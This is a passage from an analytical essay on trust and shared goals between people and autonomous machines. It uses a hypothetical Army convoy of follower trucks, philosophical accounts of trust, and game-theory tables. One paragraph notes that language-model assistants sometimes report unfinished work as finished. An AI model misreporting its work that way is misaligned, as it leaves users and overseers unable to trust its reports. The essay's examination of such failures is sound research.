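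He proposes that soldiers see themselves as handlers of autonomous systems, much like dog handlers, and says this makes clear that people are responsible for the outcomes. He hopes that people will eventually treat these systems as collaborators. He acknowledges that machines differ from animals in many ways. One difference that matters for trust is that a handler can depend partly on her dog's attachment to her, which loosely resembles the good will Baier had in mind, while a machine has no such attachment.

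### What the CSET definition describes

The CSET definition does not define reliance under any of these accounts. The retired engineer, for instance, is confident in the trucks but does not depend on them. The confidence the definition describes is usually a belief that would support reliance if he ever had to depend on the trucks.

| Account | What trust requires | Could a follower truck be the trustee? | What the CSET definition describes |
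|---|---|---|---|
| Baier; Jones | Reliance on good will, or optimism about it | Not without a will | A belief that supports reliance |
| Holton | A readiness to feel betrayed | Yes, if the soldier takes that stance, though it may be misplaced | A belief that supports reliance |
| Hardin | A trustee with a stake in the relationship | No, but its manufacturer could | A belief like the one that the sun will rise |
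| Hawley | A trustee with a commitment | No, but the Army could | A belief that supports reliance |
| *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* | Doing one's part in a joint enterprise, relying on the other to do theirs | Only if it can have a part | One possible reason for joining the enterprise |
| Nguyen | Relying without questioning | Yes | A belief that may lead someone to stop questioning |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Vulnerability, and an expectation that a contract will hold | Yes | Trust, provided the user has something to lose |
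| Wood | Performance trust, moral trust or both | Yes | Performance trust |

A belief can count as trust. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues that to trust someone fully is to have a trusting belief about her, and that anyone who needs extra reasons, such as the value of the friendship, falls short of full trust. Most of the accounts in the table reject the CSET definition because the confidence it describes is only about what the system will conclude and can do, not why the system would do it for this particular person.

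For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether we call the soldier's attitude trust or reliance. If the trucks' brakes are faulty, she needs to know how often they fail, and engineers should repair them either way. Konaev and colleagues could replace "trust" with "confidence" in most of their recommendations on testing without losing anything.

The label may affect how people behave towards a machine. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a human or an autonomous partner, and either treated it as a teammate or directed it as a tool. Participants collaborated more with teammates and sent them more messages about the task, and they sent as many of these to the machine as to the human. But they sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to humans. The experimenters varied the word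 "teammate" and the working arrangement that went with it, not the word "trust", so the result is only suggestive. It does indicate that people can work closely with a machine without treating it entirely as a person.

The definition of trust also matters to anyone who tries to increase it. A programme that builds trust in the trucks would teach soldiers to stop checking them if trust is Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, but would teach them when to check if trust is justified confidence. An official who orders more trust without saying which kind could get either result.

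Accounts of trust based on good will, interests or commitment are also useful because they identify people the soldier can question. She can ask the truck what it will do if her vehicle hits a mine, and its answer may be accurate. But if she wants someone to promise to come back for her, she has to ask the commander who approved the truck's settings.

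## What it means for a person and a machine to share a goal

A commander who promises to come back for a soldier shares a goal with that soldier. People also say that machines share their users' goals, which can mean at least three things. The machine may serve the person's goal, as a thermostat does by keeping a room warm. The machine may represent the goal and adjust its plans to reach it. Or the person and the machine may be committed to the goal together, and both know that they are.

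### Serving a goal

A simple thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets warm enough. This suits a person who wants to be comfortable, but nothing in the device represents the person or their wish, so it would also heat an empty house.

In this sense, the follower trucks serve the crew's goals until the mine goes off, and stop serving them afterwards although they drive exactly as before. Whether a machine serves someone's goal therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the machine, so an engineer can't tell by inspecting the software alone.

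This sense is also too easy to satisfy. When the trucks stop at a felled tree, they serve the goal of the ambushers who put it there, but nobody would say that they share that goal. Requiring that the designers meant the machine to serve the person in question would exclude the ambushers, but it might also exclude the crew, if the designers had only the Army's deliveries in mind.

### Representing a goal

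A machine represents a goal if it contains a description of an outcome and uses that description to choose what to do. Suppose one truck has the goal of reaching the depot by dawn, and another only replays a recorded route there. They behave identically when the route is clear, but if a bridge is down, the first truck searches for another route and the second stops.

The description of the goal may still differ from what the person wants. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of online driving directions services, which could find the fastest route, the shortest route or one that avoided highways. A traveller might instead want the least confusing route, which depends on the roads and landmarks she already knows.

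They also describe a simulator study in which pilots entered altitude limits for a descent into the flight computer and then received a change of runway. The limits still applied, but the computer deleted them when the pilots entered the new runway, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Another 12 noticed but couldn't recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A human copilot would have known that the limits didn't depend on the choice of runway. The pilots thought of them as applying to any approach, but the computer had stored them as details of one.

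Even if a truck's description of its goal matches the commander's goal perfectly, his having that goal may not be the reason the truck has it. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) contrasts goals imposed on an agent from outside with goals the agent adopts from someone else, whether through an order, help, exchange or cooperation. The difference matters when the other person's goal changes. If the outpost surrenders and the commander no longer wants the ammunition to arrive, a human driver who hears the news on the radio will probably turn back, or at least ask, while a truck with an imposed goal will carry on until somebody changes the setting.

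An agent that adopts a goal also has to decide how closely to follow the request. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, by Falcone and Castelfranchi, proposes a theory of how much one agent delegates to another and how much help it gets back. At one extreme, the helper does literally what someone asked. It may also depart from the request to serve the goal behind it. A truck that departed from its orders in this way might keep its cargo out of enemy hands, but it would be harder to predict and would have to be right about what the commander wanted.

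### Being committed together

Two parties can each represent the same goal without sharing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of a paranoid conspiracy theorist, who is right that it would be awful if everyone were out to get him and were working together to do so. Enemies who each planned to harm him separately would have the same goal, but they would not be working together.

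Many philosophers think that what the separate enemies lack is a shared intention. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds one from the ordinary intentions of individuals. His example is two people who intend to travel to Boston together:

1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car.
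3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman argues that people with these attitudes will normally act together. To avoid circularity, he uses "together" in the first condition so loosely that it covers two strangers on the same plane. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, finds a similar distinction in Bratman's earlier work "somewhat superfluous". But without such a distinction, Bratman would be explaining acting together in terms of an intention to act together.

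On Bratman's account, the travellers can have different reasons for going to Boston, and they needn't owe each other anything. He imagines admirers of Ayn Rand who insist that they have no obligations to one another but can still play in a string quartet. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who has debated the subject with him for many years, thinks that people who act together do take on obligations.

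A crew and four human drivers could easily meet Bratman's conditions. The automated trucks roughly meet some of them, since they adjust to the lead truck and the crew can find out how they work. But their settings don't refer to anything the crew intends, and they continue to the outpost when the crew cannot. Engineers could perhaps change both by giving the trucks a model of the crew's plan and having them abandon the delivery whenever the crew does. Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, and he allows that other mechanisms might serve the same function, so listing the conditions a machine fails doesn't prove that it can't share an intention.

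A shared intention would also give the injured crew less assurance of rescue than they might hope for. In Bratman's theory, a traveller has reason to help with his companion's luggage because he intends that they both make the trip. If the companion becomes too ill to travel, this reason disappears. Likewise, if human drivers and the crew shared only an intention to deliver the ammunition together, that intention would give the drivers no reason to rescue the crew after the mine. The drivers would need to have intended from the start that everyone get home, or to have some other reason, such as a duty to the crew.

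### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues study how people coordinate in relay races, traffic and operating rooms, and ask what automation would need to do the same. They argue that coordination depends on a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to take part in the work and do what coordinating it requires. Members agree to be reasonably predictable and to correct mistaken beliefs that could disrupt the work. They also agree to relax some of their own short-term goals for longer-term ones, and to tell the others before they drop out.

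One example, simplified from the work of the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, is a convoy. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way, so he follows Alice, who lives nearby. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would like and give up a shorter but more complicated route. If either decides to leave the convoy, they have to tell the other.

The arrangement can break down if a third person makes it. Bob may not be sure that Alice has agreed to lead him. When she turns down one side street after another, he may conclude that she is lost and drive off, while she circles back to look for him. Klein and colleagues take this to show how hard it is to arrange a compact by proxy. The military convoy is arranged almost entirely by proxy, because the soldier deals with a commander, who approved settings that somebody else wrote.

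The compact doesn't require a common goal. Drivers on a highway have different destinations, and each mainly wants to arrive safely, but they still have to coordinate. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to show that he is temporarily not following all the usual rules. Klein and colleagues criticise definitions of coordination based on a common goal because these overlook how several goals can interact and conflict. On their account, team members need some alignment between their goals and a willingness to adjust them.

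The trucks in the wrecked convoy met part of the compact. They were predictable, and they gave notice of when they would leave by answering the crew's question before departure. But they had no way to relax the delivery goal once the crew was hurt. A human driver might also have gone on if the outpost needed the ammunition badly enough, but he could have considered stopping.

### Predictability, common ground and directability

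One of the three requirements Klein and colleagues list for joint work is that participants can predict each other. This is difficult with advanced cockpit automation, and pilots have often wondered what it was doing, why, and what it would do next.

They also need common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and can take for granted. In a relay race, a runner who says "stick" doesn't have to explain that she is about to hand over the baton. In one flight simulation, a crew suspected a fuel leak from one wing, which would have made the aircraft unbalanced. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no because he was managing to keep the plane level, although it was handling badly. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

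The remaining requirement is directability, the ability of members to deliberately redirect one another as conditions and priorities change. Directability can partly replace a shared goal. A truck whose programming contains no description of rescue will still help the crew if they can order it to stop. But an injured crew may be unable to give the order.

These requirements can conflict, because an agent that adapts to its users becomes harder for them to predict. Klein and colleagues discuss one remedy: enforcing limits from outside the agent, so that a faulty or malicious agent can't bypass them. A limit such as "never pass a disabled vehicle with people inside" would protect the crew whatever goal the truck was pursuing, provided the truck could recognise the situation.

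Fixed limits won't cover every case, so Klein and colleagues also want agents to take part in goal negotiation. An agent should convey its current and potential goals, let people foresee the consequences of a change, and be able to reason about and modify its goals. They contrast this with traditional planning software, which takes a set of goals and produces a plan as if it were complete. At the wreck, a truck that could negotiate would report that it could either reach the outpost on time or stay with the crew until help arrived, and request a decision about which mattered more. Somebody would have to determine whose decision counted, because the crew, the commander and the outpost might disagree. If anyone on the radio could persuade the truck to abandon its delivery, the enemy could easily stop it too.

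Bradshaw, who co-wrote the chapter, later worked with Matthew Johnson and others on a method called coactive design, published in 2014. It starts from how people and machines depend on each other instead of how independent the machine can be. Designers go through a job step by step and ask who can do each part, who could help, and what each party has to observe, predict and direct for the help to work. Some dependence is unavoidable because one party can't do the step alone, and some is optional but useful. For example, a follower truck may be able to drive itself along a muddy road but do better if the soldier ahead can warn it about a soft verge.

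Designers can do all this without settling whether the truck has a goal of its own. The same is true of the networks in Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), which record who depends on whom and what each agent believes about the others' trustworthiness. Falcone and Castelfranchi intend their analysis to cover neutral and conflicting interactions as well as collaboration, so the ambushers, who depend on the trucks' stopping, would appear in such a network alongside the crew.

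### What machines can do now

In 2004 Klein and colleagues concluded that "no form of automation today or on the horizon" could fully enter the compacts people make with each other. They could imagine, "by stretching", future agents taking part as a young child does, interpreting language too literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuance.

Much of this is out of date for conversation. A language-model assistant in 2025 or 2026 has most of the skills that goal negotiation requires. It can ask a traveller which landmarks she knows and suggest a route she would find simple. It can also state the goal it is working on, point out that two instructions conflict and propose a compromise.

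Current systems do less well on other parts of the compact. A program can give notice before dropping out only if it detects that it is failing, and assistants sometimes report unfinished work as finished. They can also lose track of an early instruction during a long task, much as the flight computer lost its altitude limits. They may be less predictable than older automation, because small changes in the wording of a request can change what they do.

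Klein and colleagues also require an agent to "accept" the joint goals, and conversation is poor evidence that it has. An assistant can easily say "I'll warn you before I stop," but the only way to test whether it will is to put it in situations where it has to stop. Engineers could connect a language model to a follower truck and have it discuss the mission with the crew, but the discussion would help only if the software that drives the truck used what the model and the crew had agreed.

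### The objection that people don't collaborate with products

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to describing machines as collaborators or co-workers at all. According to *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), an account of their paper by CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, their main premise is that collaborators have, or behave as if they have, similar status. This means that both are capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility, which current AI is not. A machine may be fairly independent in how it pursues its ends, but at least one person always chooses those ends, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people working with the machine. Evans, Robbins and Bryson add that AI at work is mainly an extension of capital rather than labour, and that most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong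 to their employer.

This describes the convoy very well. The Army owns the trucks and chose their goals, and a soldier who thought of them as comrades might forget this when it mattered most. This is a strong objection to the claim that person and machine are committed to a goal together, because the Army would still control the trucks' software even if they met every one of Bratman's conditions.

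Similar status seems too strict a condition for collaboration in general. A surgeon collaborates with a student who can't yet operate alone. Soldiers, including conscripts, work together under orders for ends that other people chose. Evans, Robbins and Bryson could reply that a conscript can still refuse an order and be held responsible for what he does. That is a good reply, but it makes the condition responsibility rather than status, and a machine could presumably help with a task without being responsible for it.

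Klein and colleagues faced an earlier version of the objection from the computer scientist William Clancey, who preferred to call software agents "assistants". He thought true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project and not just a task. They were sympathetic, but kept the word "teamwork" because it might help designers build automation that surprises people less. This defence is reasonable among engineers, but less convincing when a manufacturer uses the word with soldiers, who may draw conclusions about loyalty from it.

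Another defence is ethical. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that the collaboration must be examined as a whole, because a person and a machine may each act correctly and still produce a bad result together, for instance when neither monitors the other properly. The danger is real, as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* suggests, although the ship's officers also made many mistakes of their own. But investigators can examine how people and machines interact without calling it collaboration.

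People who speak of human-machine teams can also drop the claim of joint commitment and keep the weaker senses of sharing a goal. This is compatible with the argument of Evans, Robbins and Bryson. A machine that chooses how to pursue a goal set by a person still represents that goal and adjusts its plans, and it may serve the people it works with. But under their argument, anyone who makes this weaker claim must specify whose goal the machine represents.

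### Which sense a claim needs

Many claims about teams need only one of the weaker senses.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The person and the machine produce a common outcome | The machine's operation serves the person's goal, at least while conditions hold |
| The machine works reliably but against its user's interests | Its operation fails to serve the user's goal, whatever goal it represents |
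| The machine will find another way if the plan fails | It represents the goal accurately enough to choose new means |
| People trust a machine more if they think it has their goals | They believe that it represents or serves their goals, whether or not it does |
| The machine will renegotiate when goals conflict | It represents several people's goals and can change its own |
| The machine owes its teammates help or an explanation | It is committed to the goal with them, and the commitment creates obligations |

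Well-founded trust could depend on sharing a goal in any of these three senses. If the soldier will only drive the route on which the Army tested the trucks, it may be enough that their operation serves her goals there. If she has to take them somewhere new, she will want them to represent her goals, including getting home. If she wants to be owed an apology when they leave her behind, someone must have committed to bringing her back.

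## The argument that trust in a team depends on shared goals

A soldier who takes the trucks down an untested road can learn only so much from their record on tested ones. This is the starting point of an argument that well-founded trust in a teammate requires a shared goal. Konaev and colleagues write that shared goals help trust to develop, but they don't argue that trust needs them. One can assemble such an argument from later work on people and automation:

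1. Teammates sometimes have to act in situations that nobody specified in advance.
2. A record of performance is good evidence only about situations like those in which the teammate earned it.
3. In other situations, what a teammate does depends on the goal it pursues.
4. So a person can be justifiably confident that a teammate will serve the team in those situations only if she has grounds for believing that its goal is the team's.

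The trucks can share the crew's goal in a weaker sense than being committed to it. It is enough here that they represent the goal or merely serve it.

### Situations nobody specified

In *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, Chiou (2016) expects people and increasingly independent machines to face more situations they cannot plan for. In a crisis, people often lack the right information to act quickly. A combat convoy is an extreme case, because the enemy is trying to create situations the Army has not prepared for.

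The argument can't show that all trust in machines depends on shared goals, because engineers can specify some narrow tasks completely. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, accept that dividing work between people and machines in advance suited the mass production lines of the early twentieth century. If a machine fits the same door to the same car all day, engineers can list nearly everything that might go wrong, and a worker beside it needs to know only how often something does. One might doubt, though, that a door-fitting machine is a teammate.

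The Army could try to make the convoy's task equally narrow by keeping the trucks on tested roads. It could also give the trucks one instruction for every unforeseen situation, such as "if in doubt, stop", but stopping is sensible at a flooded ford and may be fatal in an ambush. Whoever chose that instruction was presumably trying to protect something, perhaps the cargo or pedestrians, and the soldier still needs to know whether she wants to protect the same thing.

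### How far a record reaches

The trucks' record on dry roads, however long, did not show how they would cross a ford. A record can also go out of date. The National Academies warn of "concept drift", in which current situations come to differ from those a system was trained for, and say it can harm the alignment of goals as well as trust.

A system's record is a better guide to how it will behave in new conditions when people understand what produced that record. Engineers who know how a truck's brakes work can predict from tests on gravel roughly how it will stop on wet grass. So the premise about records holds for a record alone, but less well when the record comes with an explanation. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because if a machine plans its own route, an explanation of how it works has to include its goals.

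It can also be hard to tell which situations are alike. A truck's sensors may register an empty wreck and a wreck with injured soldiers inside as the same obstacle. A thousand successful manoeuvres around empty wrecks would then look like an excellent record for the situation that matters most to the crew, who would have no warning that the truck would leave the injured soldiers there.

### What a teammate pursues

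The premise about goals fits people well. Chiou describes research on how hospital units respond when an emergency department meets unexpected demand. Some units act defensively, for example by borrowing resources before they need them without considering what other units need. Some withdraw and manage alone because they don't think sharing is worth the effort. Others pool their resources. Two units with equally skilled staff could respond in opposite ways because one is protecting itself and the other is protecting the hospital. The example illustrates the premise but doesn't prove it, since a unit might also hoard beds because it doesn't know how badly another unit needs them.

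A truck that only replays a recorded route has no goal, so the premise applies only to machines that represent an outcome and choose actions to reach it.

Even then, the goal explains only part of what the machine does. It may have the right goal but lack the skill to achieve it. It may also act on a wider range of information than the person has, which the National Academies point out can lead people to distrust a system that performs well. Suppose a follower truck leaves the road because a drone has detected mines ahead, and the crew, who can't see the drone's data, think it is abandoning them. The truck and the crew may still share the goal of arriving safely and differ only on what to do next, although the National Academies describe the result of such conflicts as misaligned goals.

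The premise should therefore be that a teammate's behaviour in a new situation depends partly on its goal. This is enough for the argument if the goal has a large effect on the behaviour.

### How much a matching goal is worth

An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose a soldier enters a situation that nobody tested. Let *a* be the chance that the machine's goal matches hers there, and *s* the chance that it succeeds if the goals match. If they don't match, she may still get what she wants by luck, or because the machine's goal happens to require the same actions. Call that chance *m*. The chance that she gets what she wants is

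a·s + (1 − a)·m

The figures below are purely illustrative and come from no study.

| Case | a | s | m | Chance that her goal is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| More skilled machine | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Better matched goal | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Perfect skill | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Perfect match | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
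| Mismatch does less harm | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Improving the match from 0.80 to 0.90 helps her more than improving the machine's skill from 0.95 to 0.99. This comparison slightly favors the match, which improves by ten percentage points while skill improves by only four. Per point, the gains are almost the same, since one more point of skill adds 0.80 of a point to her chances and one more point of match adds 0.85. The main difference is that skill has less room to improve. The machine already succeeds 95 times in 100, so even perfect skill would raise her chances only to 0.82.

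The formula also answers the objection that shared goals are worthless without competence. Making the goals match raises her chances from *m* to *s*, a gain of *s* − *m*. If the machine is so bad that *s* is also 0.10, the gain is zero and its goal makes no difference to her. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When Does Competence Matter*, note that research on trust between people treats character and competence as the two fundamental attributes of a trustee, and both as crucial. The objection therefore refutes the view that a shared goal is enough for trust, but not the argument's weaker claim that trust needs one.

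Competence can make a mismatch worse. Suppose the early trucks couldn't steer round a wreck, so they stopped behind it and happened to stay with the crew. Better software would raise *s*, but it could also reduce *m* to zero because the trucks could now drive past it. With *s* at 0.99 and *m* at zero, the soldier's chances are 0.79, barely better than before the upgrade.

The last row of the table is the biggest problem for the argument. If the crew can order the trucks to stop, or if a fixed rule forbids the trucks to pass a disabled vehicle, a mismatch in goals may do little harm. The soldier then has a 92 percent chance of getting what she wants, and a perfectly matched goal would add only three percentage points. She could be reasonably confident in the trucks without thinking they share her goal.

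The conclusion is therefore too strong as stated. She needs reason to believe either that the goals match or that a mismatch wouldn't matter much. The second is hard to establish for a situation nobody specified, though an order to stop, if the crew can still give one, helps partly because nobody has to foresee the situation for it to work.

### When interests agree and when they conflict

A teammate's goals matter much more in some situations than in others. Erin Chiou and John Lee (of Lee and See) proposed a way to identify those situations in a paper first published in 2021 and printed in 2023. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Chiou writes that Lee and See's model suits a person who supervises a machine and decides whether to accept its output. She still considers their definition of trust robust, but hypothesizes that understanding trust in more independent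 machines will depend more on how each party's decisions affect the other and on whether their values align.

The 2021 paper calls this view relational because its basic unit is the pair of person and machine. As the National Academies quote it, the paper also questions whether calibrated trust is enough for good performance. Knowing exactly when to distrust a truck doesn't help a soldier if she would misjudge the same stretches of road. She may also be right to rely on a truck that drives worse than she does if this frees her to watch the hillside.

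Chiou and John Lee compare situations using situation structures, a concept from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed. A situation structure lists each party's choices, the outcomes, and how one party's outcome depends on the other's choice. With two parties and two choices each, it fits in a two-by-two table.

In a coordination problem, the parties want the same combinations of actions and only have to arrange them. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) cites a 1990 definition of coordination as managing the dependencies between activities, such as when one needs another's output, or when two use the same resource or must happen at related times. That definition does not include the parties' individual goals. In the convoy, the crew and the followers might face a coordination problem at a fork where both roads lead to the depot. Each cell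 gives the crew's score and then the followers' score, which measures how well the outcome serves the goal in their settings. The numbers are again invented.

| | Followers take the north road | Followers take the south road |
|---|---|---|
| Crew take the north road | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Crew take the south road | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The crew need to know which road the followers will take, and a radio message is enough to tell them. If the followers announce the north road, the crew don't need to ask whether they have a reason to take the other one, because neither party would benefit from separating.

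In her dissertation, Chiou defines cooperation as compromising individual goals and self-interest for shared goals and a collective interest. She illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. The convoy would face a similar problem if either the lead truck or a follower could get stuck, because waiting for a stuck vehicle delays the other and exposes it to attack.

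| | Followers wait for a stuck crew | Followers drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Crew wait for stuck followers | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Crew drive on | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Followers with these scores do best by driving on, whether or not the crew would wait for them. Driving on gives them 5 instead of 3 if the crew would wait, and 1 instead of 0 if it would not. The crew may know that the followers can detect a wreck, stop safely and stay in place for hours, but still have no reason to expect them to do so.

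If the Army changes the settings to add the crew's score to the followers' own, the followers' best choice in the cooperation table changes from driving on to waiting. If the crew would wait for them, waiting earns the followers 6 and driving on earns 5. If the crew would not, waiting earns 5 and driving on earns 2. At the fork, the same change raises the followers' score for taking the same road as the crew from 3 to 6 and leaves their score for taking a different road at 0, so their best choice is still to take the same road. Learning the followers' goal therefore helps the crew little at the fork, but at a breakdown that goal determines whether the followers will wait.

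The tables simplify a lot. The follower trucks don't compare scores at the roadside unless someone has built them to, and the Army has usually made the choice months earlier. Chiou accepts that real decisions often contain many smaller ones and that roles are rarely so clear. But the tables can still help a commander identify when in a mission the crew will need to know more than what the trucks can do.

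In *Committing to interdependence*, Razin and Feigh (2021) list the usual conditions for a trust game in game theory. One is temptation, meaning that the trustee would gain by betraying the trustor. Razin and Feigh observe that research on human-robot trust rarely considers what the trustee would gain from betrayal.

In their own example, a person decides whether to trust a self-driving car, and the car, or the company behind it, scores 30 for driving properly and −50 for failing. Nobody gains if the car fails, so the passenger has reason to doubt its competence but not its goal. This doesn't meet the usual conditions for a trust game. The same would be true of the followers at the fork, but not of those at the breakdown.

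### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Someone might object that goals add no evidence. The soldier can't see a goal, and if she infers it from how the trucks behave, she is still relying only on their record.

For many machines she has other evidence, because she can ask to see the settings or ask the people who chose them. This is harder with software that has learned its behaviour from examples. Even a person and a robot working side by side may not know what the other is trying to achieve, a situation that Soltanian and Zhang model as a game in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*.

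If behaviour is all she has, a goal adds no new observations, as the objection says, but it does change what she can predict from the ones she has. Suppose she thinks the settings are equally likely to favour delivery or the crew. She cannot tell which from a hundred runs without a breakdown. Then engineers stage a breakdown, and the followers stop. If crew-favouring trucks would stop 95 times in 100 and delivery-favouring trucks only 5 times in 100, she should now be 95 percent confident that the settings favour the crew. She can also use this one trial to predict what the trucks will do in situations she has never seen, such as when a crew is under fire or needs a lift home.

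The staged breakdown resembles what psychologists call a strain test, which a person passes by helping a partner when doing so is against the helper's own interests. The National Academies note that passing such a test strengthens trust between people. A truck passes only if it stops even when stopping will make its delivery late.

Watching a machine work may not reveal which goal it is pursuing. Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, give the example of a robot that might be marking hazards in a building or mapping it. Some tasks serve both goals, so a teammate who watches the robot perform them can't tell which goal it has. The researchers propose that each team member, human or robot, estimate what the others are pursuing and revise those estimates after each observation.

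Predictions from an inferred goal can be wrong because any limited set of observations fits several goals. The truck that stopped for the staged breakdown may have been set to stop for every vehicle of its own model, occupied or not, in which case the soldier would be wrong about the lift home. It is risky to infer a goal from tests that only show the machine doing well, but worthwhile if the tests were chosen to distinguish between the likely goals.

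### Whose goal counts as the team's

According to this argument, the machine's goal should be the team's, but in a team with a hierarchy, more than one goal could count as the team's. Chiou and Jessica Lee are developing criteria for judging how well a machine responds to the person it works with. One criterion is that the machine should put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of that person's own "local goals", even when they conflict. Where appropriate, the machine could also report how uncertain it is that its actions fit the shared goal.

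If the commander wanted the ammunition delivered above all, the trucks that drove past the wreck met this criterion for sharing the team's goal. They put that goal ahead of the local goal of the people bleeding by the road. A soldier who understood the criterion could be certain that the trucks shared the team's goal and therefore expect them to leave her.

The argument can still work for the commander, who wants the team's mission to succeed. It works for the soldier only if her own goal is part of the team's, or if she has accepted that it comes second. She may well have accepted this, as soldiers do, and the National Academies write that being a team player can, in the extreme, mean setting individual goals aside. But she can hardly accept a ranking nobody has told her about, and the phrase "shared goal" may lead her to assume there is none.

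Chiou and Jessica Lee still have to test their criteria. They searched research databases, found 2,981 articles with relevant titles, and chose 315 for full review. So far they report substantial support for every criterion, but much more for some of the detailed points than for others. Support in the literature would show that researchers value a machine that puts the commander first, but not that the person beside the machine has reason to trust it.

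Goals that match at first may also diverge later. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that current alignment methods typically assume people's preferences are fixed, and so miss how they depend on context. In the convoy, the crew's goal changed when the mine went off, but the trucks kept their original settings.

### The assumption that goals are shared

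Few researchers have examined these problems by studying teams whose members want different things. The National Academies' committee on human-AI teaming concluded in 2022 that most of the literature on trust in teams, AI and automation "assumes a shared goal", and that any such assumption "merits examination". The committee gave an expert judgement without a count of studies, so its conclusion can't show how widespread the assumption is. The experiment by Freedy and colleagues fits the committee's description, since the experimenters gave the participants and the simulated vehicle the same mission.

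Assuming that the goals always match sets *a* to 1 and reduces the formula above to *s*, the machine's chance of success. Participants in an experiment built on this assumption have only performance to worry about, so their trust will look like confidence in performance, as in the CSET definition. Such an experiment can't show whether the definition leaves anything out.

The committee had military operations in mind, where goals may diverge because conditions change fast and an enemy is active. A squadron leader can make some decisions on the ground, but new information may bring the wider strategy into conflict with another unit's goals. Front-line decisions may require weighing civilians' safety against the mission. In the committee's view, the question of whether to sacrifice people for a strategic goal is central to trusting an AI teammate.

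The paper takes its examples of AI team members from fiction, citing HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Murderbot, the security robot in Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red*. These examples make it easy to imagine an AI team member whose goals differ from its users' goals, but only actual cases can provide evidence of how often this happens.

The committee recommends that researchers use situation structures to design their experiments, so that they know in advance whether participants face a coordination problem or a cooperation problem. It also wants them to measure cooperation directly, as well as reliance on the machine. Following Chiou and John Lee, the committee says that the benefits of trust in coordination tend to be interpersonal, a kind of goodwill that accumulates, while in cooperation trust directly affects the outcome of the decision.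 If that is right, experiments that study only coordination will underestimate how much trust matters.

### Putting the team's goals into predictability

Hunt and colleagues go further and write the team's goals into one of the ingredients of trust. They want a definition that robots as well as people can apply to their teammates, and they start from three questions:

- Capability: is the teammate the most appropriate one for this task in this situation?
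- Predictability: is it acting in a way that fits the team's goals and set principles, and that suits its situation?
- Integrity: is it acting to support the team and the set principles?

Predictability ordinarily means that one can tell in advance what something will do. This definition also requires that what it does fit the team's goals. The trucks that alerted the crew that they would drive past a wreck, and then did so, were predictable in the ordinary sense, but whether they met this definition depends on what the team's goals were.

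Goals are one level of a hierarchy. Hunt and colleagues give the example of a team whose goal is to defuse a bomb. A legal principle might require the team to do this without loss of life. A social value might favour defusing it even if someone died, if that saved many others, and a team value might favour keeping the team able to continue its mission. They think engineers can align a robot's goals and legal principles with those of people, but doubt that anyone can put social values into a form a machine could apply. In the convoy, "deliver the ammunition" and "bring the crew home" are both easy to write down as goals. Which comes first at the wreck is a question of values, and on their view people have to make that decision.

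Their team would aim for trust that is just good enough for the task, which they call satisficing. For example, a robot might need a better estimate of a teammate's integrity before it expects that teammate to do a job acceptably. As a working hypothesis, they assume that trust in the whole team is limited by its weakest member. If only some members are needed for an action, the others' shortcomings need not hinder it.

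The 2023 paper also describes a planned experiment in which the team members' goals would not all match. People and wheeled robots would search an area by scanning tags that mark places as safe or hazardous. Scanning would help the team but use up a robot's energy, and the robot would be rewarded for saving energy. The people would have a time limit and be penalized for entering unsafe areas. At set intervals, each team member would rate whether the others were pursuing selfish or team goals. This design creates a conflict between goals, whereas most earlier work assumed that team members shared them. Because the paper describes only the plan, it can't show whether the ratings would match the goals the robots were given.

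The new definition of predictability is harder to defend than the experiment. It combines what the trucks will do with whether that is good for the team, two questions the soldier needs to keep separate. It also overlaps with integrity, which already covers whether the teammate supports the team. Its advantage is that nobody could call a machine predictable without asking what the team wants.

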